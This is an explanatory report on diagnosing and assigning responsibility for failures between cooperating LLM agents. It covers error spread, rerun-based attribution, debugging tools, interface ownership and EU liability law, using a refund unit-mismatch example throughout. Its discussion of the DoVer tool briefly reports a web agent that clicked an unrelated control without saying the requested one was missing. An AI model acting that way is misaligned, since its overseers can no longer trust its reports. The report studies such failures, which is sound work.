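The most direct attempt to estimate growth from traces comes from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They tracked one false claim through several layouts of agents and recorded who relied on it in each round. They then fitted two numbers: β, the chance that an agent's output makes a reader adopt the claim, and δ, the chance that an agent drops it. While few agents hold the claim, its growth per round is roughly

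(1 − δ) + β × ρ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the message graph, a measure of how strongly its links feed back into one another. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. With the values fitted to the decentralised layout, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the number of agents holding the claim would at first grow by a factor of about 2.5 per round. Growth slows later because an agent that already holds the claim can't adopt it again.

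*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, but with a separate number for each agent's influence on each other agent. Errors grow if the spectral radius of the matrix of these numbers exceeds 1. This suits attribution better than a single β for all agents, because an investigator can lower the entry for one link and see whether the spectral radius falls below 1.

A layout with a low ρ can still be unsafe. In a one-way chain, nothing feeds back, so ρ is 0 and the formula gives no growth, but a mistake can still pass from the first agent to the last. In Xie and colleagues' chain layout, the average agent ended with a 92% chance of holding the false claim. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures this spread by comparing the error at each stage with the error at the one before.

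Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found a related problem when they used a spectral measure to rank three layouts. Their agents had to update a small record 12 times, with 100 trials per layout:

| Layout | Spectral measure (higher should mean more error) | Average total error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 |
| Group that criticises and votes | 10 | 1,241 |
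| Four agents and a judge | 10 | 1,184 |

The observed ranking was the reverse of the predicted one. Parks and Alharthi explain that each agent adds new random errors, which build up along a chain, whereas the other layouts combine four answers, so the errors partly cancel. Their corrected formula predicts that the chain will have twice the error of the others, and the measured ratios were about 1.7 and 1.8. The test used one small model and three layouts, so it is weak evidence about which layout is best. The spectral measure was also computed from the shape of the graph, with the weights on each agent's links scaled to add up to 1, so it didn't reflect how much any agent exaggerates.

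That exaggeration is hard to measure when the signal is text, because text has no natural scale. Changing "5000 cents" to "5000 dollars" replaces one word but makes the payment 100 times larger. A gain calculated from the similarity of messages could therefore miss a large change in the amount. Where possible, an investigator should measure something with units, such as lamps ordered, dollars paid or calls made.

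An agent's gain can also change as it reads more. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that the limits its stability conditions rely on may be hard to verify for language models. It adds that these conditions can depend on quantities controlled by different agents, so it is difficult for any one agent to certify that the loop is stable.

The shop could measure the loop gain for the lamps on a test copy. It would run one trip from 100 lamps and another from 110, both with the same conversation history, and repeat each several times. If the average results are 144 and 158.4, the extra 10 lamps have become 14.4, so the gain is 1.44. But that figure applies only near 100 lamps. At 3,000, one of the agents might notice that the shop has never sold so many and refuse to add its margin, or it might double the margin.

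## What should a finding about an interaction contain, and how can it be checked?

A diagnosis needs more than a number such as a loop gain of 1.44 or an interaction index of −2. To repair the lamp orders, for example, an engineer also has to know which agents form the loop and which link to cut.

A usable format already exists for findings where the suspected cause is a step. Annotators for In and colleagues recorded the faulty step, the reason and the ideal action. A comparable standard for relations between agents is hard to find. The record proposed below combines parts of existing formats, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

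### A record with eight fields

| Field | Entry for the cents and dollars case |
|---|---|
| Agents involved | intake agent (sender), payments agent (receiver) |
| Relation at fault (link, contract, shared state or loop) | contract: the order's amount has no unit |
| Conditions for harm | any refund order, while the sender writes cents, the receiver reads dollars and nobody compares the payment with the approved refund |
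| Assumption on each side | intake: the receiver will read cents; payments: amounts arrive in dollars |
| Evidence | the request for $50, the order "5000", the payment of $5,000, and the clause on amounts in each specification |
| Counterfactual tests | the five reruns in the next table |
| Uncertainty | same result in all 20 runs of each version; one refund tested |
| Repair | the sender states the unit, and the receiver uses it and rejects orders without one |

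The first two fields follow *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which annotated 824 logs one agent-to-agent message at a time and sorted the errors into missing data, corrupted content, references whose meaning shifts between agents, and tasks beyond the receiver's ability. The refund fits at least two of these types, because an omitted unit counts as missing data and a unit mistake counts as corrupted content. The record therefore also needs each side's assumption, in this case "cents" and "dollars", and once an engineer has written those down, the choice of type hardly matters. These assumptions correspond to the process models in control-structure analysis.

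For a loop, the relation has to include the whole loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes a program that keeps calling a model as long as the model asks for web searches. The code contains a command to stop, but it ends only an inner loop, so an engineer who recorded just that line might think the program had a limit.

The conditions matter because the same fault can cause far more failures in one type of task than in another. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the content of messages in their flat workflow, 99.6% of shopping tasks failed but only 3.1% of software repairs did. When they removed part of the content instead, 53.0% of shopping tasks and 100% of software repairs failed.

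The evidence should connect the faulty message to something the receiver did and then to the harm. Even that connection doesn't prove that the message caused the harm. In the same experiments, 1,457 runs succeeded although the trace showed that the fault had affected a later step. The record therefore has a separate field for counterfactual tests. That field must describe each change exactly, since Lu and colleagues found that removing an agent and improving its prompt can give very different results. The record can express uncertainty with confidence intervals for reruns, as Shah does, and with the share of experts who agree for judgements, as In and colleagues do.

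### Reading the reruns

| Run | Order | Refund paid | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5000 | $5,000 | no |
| Intake agent writes dollars | 50 | $50 | yes |
| Payments agent reads cents | 5000 | $50 | yes |
| Both changes | 50 | $0.50 | no |
| Unit stated, conventions unchanged | 5000 cents | $50 | yes |

The unchanged run shows that the failure happens again when nobody intervenes. If it doesn't, the other runs have nothing to explain. Given a repeatable failure, the three runs that change one or both agents can come out in eight ways:

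| First agent changed | Second agent changed | Both changed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | success | success | joint failure, or one agent's error that the other could have caught |
| failure | failure | success | overdetermined failure |
| success | success | failure | mismatch failure |
| success | failure | success | fault in the first agent |
| success | failure | failure | fault in the first agent, and the change to the second does harm |
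| failure | failure | failure | cause elsewhere, or the wrong changes |

(The two rows that blame the first agent have mirror images that blame the second.)

The reruns can't settle every case. The invented discount gives three successes because the invoicing agent could have left it out, but the wrong account number with the skipped check also gives three. The two cases differ in whether the second agent had a duty to check, and an engineer can learn that only from the agent's specification.

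The run with both changes reveals a mismatch only if each team chooses its change without consulting the other. The run with the stated unit helps here because it changes neither convention. With a control for the extra wording, this run also serves as the third condition of the test for a faulty interface.

### How many reruns are enough?

A language model's choices vary, so in practice each row of the table is a success rate. A standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is

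n = 7.85 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the versions compared] / d²

where p is a version's expected success rate and d is the size of the effect to detect. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none.

Suppose the payments agent sometimes queries the amount, so 20% of unchanged runs succeed, and the team expects a change to the intake agent to raise this to 50%. Then n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.25) / 0.3², which rounds up to 36 runs of each version, or 72 in total.

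Measuring an interaction of the same size takes many more runs, because the estimate combines four uncertain rates. If either change alone gives 50% and both together also give 50%, the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. The sum in the formula rises to 0.91, so the team needs 80 runs of each of the four versions, or 320 in total.

The refund needs far fewer because its results are all or nothing. Still, after 20 identical results, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

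### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a debugging tool that automates such reruns. It splits a failed run at each point where the agents made a new plan. For each part, it uses a language model to identify a suspect step and propose an edit to the orchestrator's plan or instructions. It then restores the state just before that step, makes the edit and runs the system forward three times. The researchers had to collect new failures because the published Who&When logs contain messages but not the saved state needed to restart a run. The evidence in an interaction record should therefore include that state too.

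A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents followed the edit in at least two runs, the diagnosis is partially validated if those runs made clear progress and refuted if they didn't. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive.

| | Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | Who&When, GAIA tasks | Easier GAIA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses tested | 72 | 99 | 63 |
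| Runs that succeeded after the edit | 17.6% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| Validated | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% |
| Partially validated | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Refuted | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Inconclusive | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% |

On a set of mathematics problems with a different agent framework, 49.0% of the edited runs succeeded.

The inconclusive results are also useful. Some edits told the web-browsing agent to do things it couldn't do, such as jump to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that ability and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases.

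The validated results need more caution, because three runs is a small sample. If a task would succeed in 30% of plain reruns, an edit that has no effect has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three runs. This is a particular concern for the mathematics problems. The system failed only 214 of 2,400 on its first attempt, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. Two rival methods that criticised the finished run rescued none of 26 failed GAIA tasks, but neither reran the suspect step unedited, so that comparison doesn't measure luck either.

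A successful edit also confirms only that a repair works, not that it fixed the cause. If DoVer changed the refund order from "5000" to "50", the customer would get $50 and DoVer would treat the diagnosis that the intake agent wrote the wrong amount as validated. Ma and colleagues recognize that several different edits can rescue the same run. They judged the human labels uncertain in 14 of Who&When's 29 GAIA cases, and in five of those the problem was in coordination. In one of the five, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting that the control was missing.

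### Scoring an interaction-level finding

The cleanest way to check a finding is to plant a fault, because the tester then knows which fault the finding should identify. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests taking a correct output from a clean run, altering it to match a known type of failure, and inserting it where one agent delegates to another. A sketch of the control structure can help testers choose which of these handoffs to use.

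To create a mismatch, the tester has to give two agents specifications that each work alone but disagree about a unit, a time zone or the meaning of "approved", because altering a message won't produce one. The test set should also include single-agent faults and runs with no fault, so that a tool that always attributes failures to the contract scores lower. Good scores on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, and they didn't in BLADE's audit of handoffs.

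Partial credit is easiest to interpret if the parts stay separate. Hou and colleagues already score the kind of error, its location and the two together, and Chen and colleagues report how often a tool gets within a set distance of the right step. For the refund, the scores might look like this:

| Tool's answer | Right agents | Right relation | Repair works on new refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two agents disagree about the unit; state it | yes | yes | yes |
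| The order lost its last digits between the two agents; resend it | yes | no | no |
| The intake agent wrote the wrong amount; write 50 | one of two | no | yes |

The tool that blames a damaged order deserves some credit for sending the engineer to the right pair of agents. It deserves more credit in a larger team, because two agents form only one pair but ten form 45. The tool that blames the intake agent shows why a working repair can't be the only score. Its repair also needs to be tested on the other agents that read the same orders.

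Repairs are worth testing on new runs because many plausible ones don't help. In *BRIDGE*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in handoffs and continued each run twice from the same point, once with a repair and once without. They labelled a repair helpful if only the repaired run succeeded, harmful if only the unrepaired run succeeded, and neutral if the outcomes matched. When they made repairs without first selecting promising ones, 87.5% failed to improve the outcome.

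Their full system uses these results to decide when to step in. On one benchmark with a DeepSeek model, it raised the success rate from 63.3% to 75.6%. Compared with the unassisted system, it had 16 wins and five losses. A score for repairs should count losses as well as wins.

### Do any benchmarks label relations?

In and colleagues compare five datasets, which label whole runs, agents or steps. None of the five labels links. Other work covers parts of what is missing:

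| Source | What it labels | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | errors in messages between agents | contracts and loops as separate categories |
| Zhou and colleagues | planted faults, with the affected link | conflicting specifications; scores for attribution |
| *When Agents Do Not Stop* | loops without an adequate limit | traces, since the labels apply to source code |

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, comes close to labelling contracts. When a finished agent violates the contract for its task, a published script checks whether the orchestrator never obtained the required field, failed to pass it on, or passed it to a sub-agent that still made a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost a field at the handoff in four of 18 builds. But all of these labels presuppose a correct contract, so none covers a contract that was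 itself inadequate. It is hard to find a public benchmark that scores tools on naming faulty links, contracts and loops in traces.

### Could this format explain anything?

A record with more fields gives a tool more ways to make a finding look convincing. Almost any trace contains a message that could have been clearer, so when a run fails, the tool can attribute the failure to that message.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled errors in debates between agents. For the comparison with successful debates, they used annotations made without knowledge of the outcome. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. A wrong framing of the question that persisted after correction was more common in failed debates (60%) than in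 successful ones (8%), but part of that gap follows almost by definition, because a group that keeps the wrong framing will rarely reach the right answer.

In their comparisons, giving agents a way to retrieve documents helped most. It cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4% and also reduced premature agreement. Explicit roles and a hierarchy did not significantly reduce failures overall. An investigator who saw agents agreeing too early might have rewritten the rules of debate when the agents mainly lacked evidence.

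A reasonable safeguard is to require every interaction-level finding to include a prediction, written down before the test, that does not follow from the best per-agent diagnosis. If both diagnoses predict the results equally well, the engineer should keep the per-agent one, which is simpler and usually easier to act on.

The refund example passes this test. A bookkeeping agent reads the same orders in cents, and its records should be wrong if the intake agent simply writes wrong amounts, but correct if the two specifications conflict. The shop can check the books to find out which. If the specifications do conflict, two uncoordinated repairs should also produce a refund of 50 cents.

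If the contract caused the invented discount, another agent with the same specification should invent discounts too. If a replacement doesn't, the fault belongs to the original agent.

Preferring a per-agent diagnosis is justified only after a test that could distinguish a per-agent fault from an interaction, such as the run with both changes in the refund case. But testing all 45 pairs in a team of ten agents for interactions, with a 5% false-alarm rate, will flag about two pairs by chance even if no agents interact, so the engineer should rerun any flagged pair on new requests before changing a contract.

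## Who should own and repair the interface between agents?

When reruns show that a contract is at fault, no one at the shop is responsible for changing it. Companies usually assign people to agents and leave the connections between agents to whoever notices a problem. The intake team tests its agent against a stand-in for the payments agent, a small program that accepts orders and replies "completed". The intake team wrote the stand-in, so it treats amounts as cents. The payments team tests its agent with made-up orders in dollars. Both sets of tests pass every night, and neither can detect the mismatch in units.

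The problem is harder if a separate company runs the payments agent. Neither firm can read the other's prompts or logs or order the other to make changes. Their commercial contract may cover fees and response times without defining what "amount" means.

Owning an interface involves at least six jobs:

| Job | In the cents and dollars case |
|---|---|
| Write the contract | state the unit, and what the receiver does if it is missing |
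| Test both sides together | send a $50 refund through the two real agents before launch and after every change |
| Keep logs | record the order and the amount paid under one refund number |
| Approve changes | let neither team switch conventions until every reader of the orders has agreed |
| Stop the exchange | hold payments as soon as one differs from the approved refund |
| Repair after a failure | change the contract, recover the $4,950 and correct any affected records |

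Different people can do different jobs, but an owner who writes the contract can't prevent the next $5,000 payment without the power to stop payments.

### Integrators, senders, receivers and joint documents

The simplest arrangement is for an integrator, a team or firm responsible for the assembled system, to own every interface. Within the shop, the manager could give a third team this role, and its first test with both real agents would reveal the overpayment. Between two firms, the integrator might be a contractor or a marketplace that sets terms for both. But an outside integrator depends on each firm to report its changes, including a switch to a new language model.

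In many software services, the receiver owns the interface. For example, the payments team publishes a rule that amounts are in dollars, and every sender has to follow it. If an order of "5000" for a $50 refund then leads to a $5,000 payment, the error is the intake team's. If the sender owns the interface and defines amounts as cents, the same payment is the payments team's error. Either choice makes a mismatch an ordinary fault in one agent, and the teams can choose whichever is more convenient before anything goes wrong.

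It is often more convenient for the side with more counterparts to own the interface. A payments company that serves 200 shops can't keep 200 definitions of an amount, so it should own the definition. Inside the shop, the bookkeeping agent also reads the intake agent's orders, which is a reason for the intake agent, as the sender, to own the definition there. Some software teams also use consumer-driven contract testing as a safeguard, in which each reader gives the sender a test that every new version must pass. The payments team's test would require an order for $50 to contain "50", and the intake agent would fail it on the first run.

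Aerospace projects often use an interface control document that two organisations agree on and neither may change alone. It can cover connectors, voltages, data formats and units. For two firms with refund agents, a page or two might be enough.

Such a document doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a unit error much like the shop's. The interface specification required the contractor's ground software to report thruster impulse in newton-seconds, but the software used pound-force seconds. Navigators therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of about 4.45. Because a specification existed, investigators could tell which side had departed from it. But the project neglected other parts of ownership. NASA's investigation board criticised the testing of the ground software, and found that people who noticed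 discrepancies during the flight had relied on email instead of the formal reporting procedure.

### Who governs MCP and A2A?

A standards body can also own a protocol that many firms share. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the two main agent protocols, MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents. It began in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, with MCP among its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A, which Google launched in April 2025, joined on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

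According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the foundation's board decides on investment, budgets, members and new projects, while each project, including MCP, sets its own technical direction. According to MCP's governance page, two lead maintainers make the final decision and work with six other core maintainers. They all serve as individuals, so no company has a reserved seat. A2A's governance page, by contrast, describes a steering committee of eight seats, each held by a company. It isn't clear whether the committee will keep that form under the foundation.

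The MCP maintainers accept responsibility for the specification, its documentation and proposed changes. Their governance rules don't require them to test products that use MCP, investigate failures or compensate anyone. Contributors supply code and specifications under the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers the work "as is" and disclaims liability for damage unless the law or a written agreement requires it. This seems reasonable for people who give away a specification and can't see who uses it.

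A protocol can have an owner even when a particular interface has none. If both refund teams had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol's rule that amounts are in minor units, such as cents, the payments team would have been wrong to read dollars, but somebody at the shop would still have had to run the test and stop the payments. MCP and A2A leave units to developers, so teams that use only those protocols also have to write the rule.

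### An Australian framework for agents of different firms

Reid and colleagues' framework, which earlier sections have drawn on, is the most direct attempt to work out who can do these jobs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it from the Gradient Institute and published it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share:

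| Tier | Shared governance | Who can act | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | one organisation governs every agent | that organisation | the manager orders both teams to use one unit |
| Federated | several organisations accept common rules | each organisation for its own agents; the agreement and shared systems for what passes between them | the agreement defines "amount", and a shared platform rejects orders without a unit |
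| Open | none that anyone can assume | each organisation for its own agents; the rest needs collective action | the payments firm can refuse unclear orders, but can't make strangers write clear ones |

Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority, including a team, as an organisation, so the shop may be closer to the second tier than its manager thinks.

At that tier they describe the refund problem almost exactly. They use the term semantic divergence for agents that share field names, units or deadlines but interpret them differently, and they warn that a common message format doesn't prevent it. They recommend that the agreement between the firms include several remedies, such as a shared vocabulary and joint tests. It should also specify which interpretation is authoritative in a dispute, so that recovery isn't blocked when both firms make "symmetric claims" that their own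 agent acted correctly. The shop's two teams could make the same claims.

Other remedies apply to the shared systems. Before a transaction, both agents would state its terms in a fixed form, and a clearance period would give people time to cancel. In the refund case, one agent would state $50 and the other $5,000 before the money left the account. Each firm would also sign its own section of a joint log. The signature shows that the firm stands by the record, but not that the recorded action happened.

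Reid and colleagues suggest naming responsible roles in advance, such as system owners or the people who approve actions, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive culprit. This would work for the refund, where no such culprit exists.

The framework identifies who could act and offers a selection of controls, but it doesn't assign duties, prescribe controls or recommend policy. It also has gaps in open environments, where no standards body has brought operators together to halt a failure that spreads across their platforms. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* gives organisations the simpler advice to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents operate in a shared environment.

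### What European law requires

Two European laws impose duties on firms that supply parts of a larger system. Article 25 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring or credit scoring and some safety components of regulated products. The main duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that supplies an AI system, tool, service or component for use in the high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties.

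This is close to the integrator model, because one firm answers for the assembled system and its suppliers have to cooperate. Another firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then generally has to help the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change of use.

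Those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign an agreement, unless the tool or component is a general-purpose AI model. MCP's maintainers therefore probably wouldn't have to sign one with a firm that builds a high-risk system on their protocol.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 25 probably won't apply to the shop even then.

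The other law is the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product. It entitles people to compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial loss, so the shop couldn't use it to recover its $4,950.

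A medical version of the case shows what the directive does. Suppose a dosing agent writes "500", meaning micrograms, and another firm's infusion pump reads milligrams and injures a patient. Several provisions bear on the claim:

- In deciding whether the pump is defective, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The pump's maker therefore can't rely only on the fact that the pump met its own specification.
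- The dosing agent can count as a component of the pump even though it is only connected to it. Its maker is liable if the agent was defective and made the pump defective, provided that the connection was within the pump maker's control, for example because the pump maker authorised it.
- A component's maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its manufacturer's instructions.
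- If both firms are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

Courts can also order a firm to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. This matters for a failure between agents because the patient is unlikely to have either firm's specification.

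### Agents that meet at run time

Both laws are easiest to apply when one firm has chosen to build another's product into its own. But agents can also find each other through a public directory, exchange a few messages and never interact again. Suppose the dosing agent found a pharmacy's agent this way, and neither firm had heard of the other.

Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers whose products are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. It doesn't settle whether this covers an agent that another agent contacts for a minute, and two firms can hardly sign an agreement before their agents meet if neither firm planned the meeting. Under the directive, a component's maker is liable only if the manufacturer of the larger product controlled the connection. A firm that publicly invites every agent to connect might have consented to all the resulting connections, or to none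 in particular. Courts haven't ruled on this because the new rules don't apply yet.

If the two agents count as separate products, the patient has to establish that at least one was defective. Joint liability helps only after that, because it applies to firms already liable. If a court found that neither firm could have foreseen the other's unit, the patient might have no claim under the directive. Neither law covers who has to repair the interface afterwards or who pays for testing the agents together. The parties have to rely on contracts and national law for money lost in a bad refund.

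### Does blaming the interface let everyone escape?

A critic could say that attributing failures to the interface will make this worse. If an investigator reports that the contract was at fault, both companies can accept the report and pay nothing. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. The companies might even have a reason not to compare their specifications, because a firm that knows about a conflict is easier to blame than one that never looked.

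The risk is real, but it comes from treating causation as the only ground for a duty. As the first section noted, identifying what caused a harm doesn't settle who must answer for it. A company can owe a repair because it promised one, because it had the authority to stop the exchange, or because it could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) develops the last idea, arguing that the cost of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider".

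Within the shop, the manager should probably own the interface, since they could have asked for both specifications and compared them in an hour. Between firms, the owner may be the payments company. If it serves 200 shops, one rule refusing orders without a unit would catch the same conflict at all of them. Each shop would still have to add the unit, but it would learn this from the refusal.

Hindsight makes this test look easier than it is. After the overpayment, everybody knows that the unit was the problem, but beforehand the specifications may have contained 50 fields that two teams could read differently. A fair test compares what each party would have spent looking for conflicts, not fixing this one. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff similarly asked which party was better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

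Placing the whole cost on one side also gives the other little reason to be careful. If the payments company always pays, a shop may stop checking its orders. The two firms can avoid this by dividing the duties, so that the shop must state the unit, the payments company must refuse orders without one, and each pays for losses caused by its own breach.

They also need a clause for failures in which both sides kept to the contract, since otherwise neither would be held responsible. The clause could split the loss equally, which would be $2,475 each for this refund, and name the firm that must propose a repair. It should also suspend the exchange until both firms have tested the repair together, so that neither gains by delaying.

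Firms whose agents meet at run time have no such clause. Until a law or a shared platform supplies one, each firm can have its agent refuse any order whose amount and currency the other side won't confirm. The firm will lose some sales, but it won't have to dispute with an unfamiliar firm which of them should have compared the specifications.
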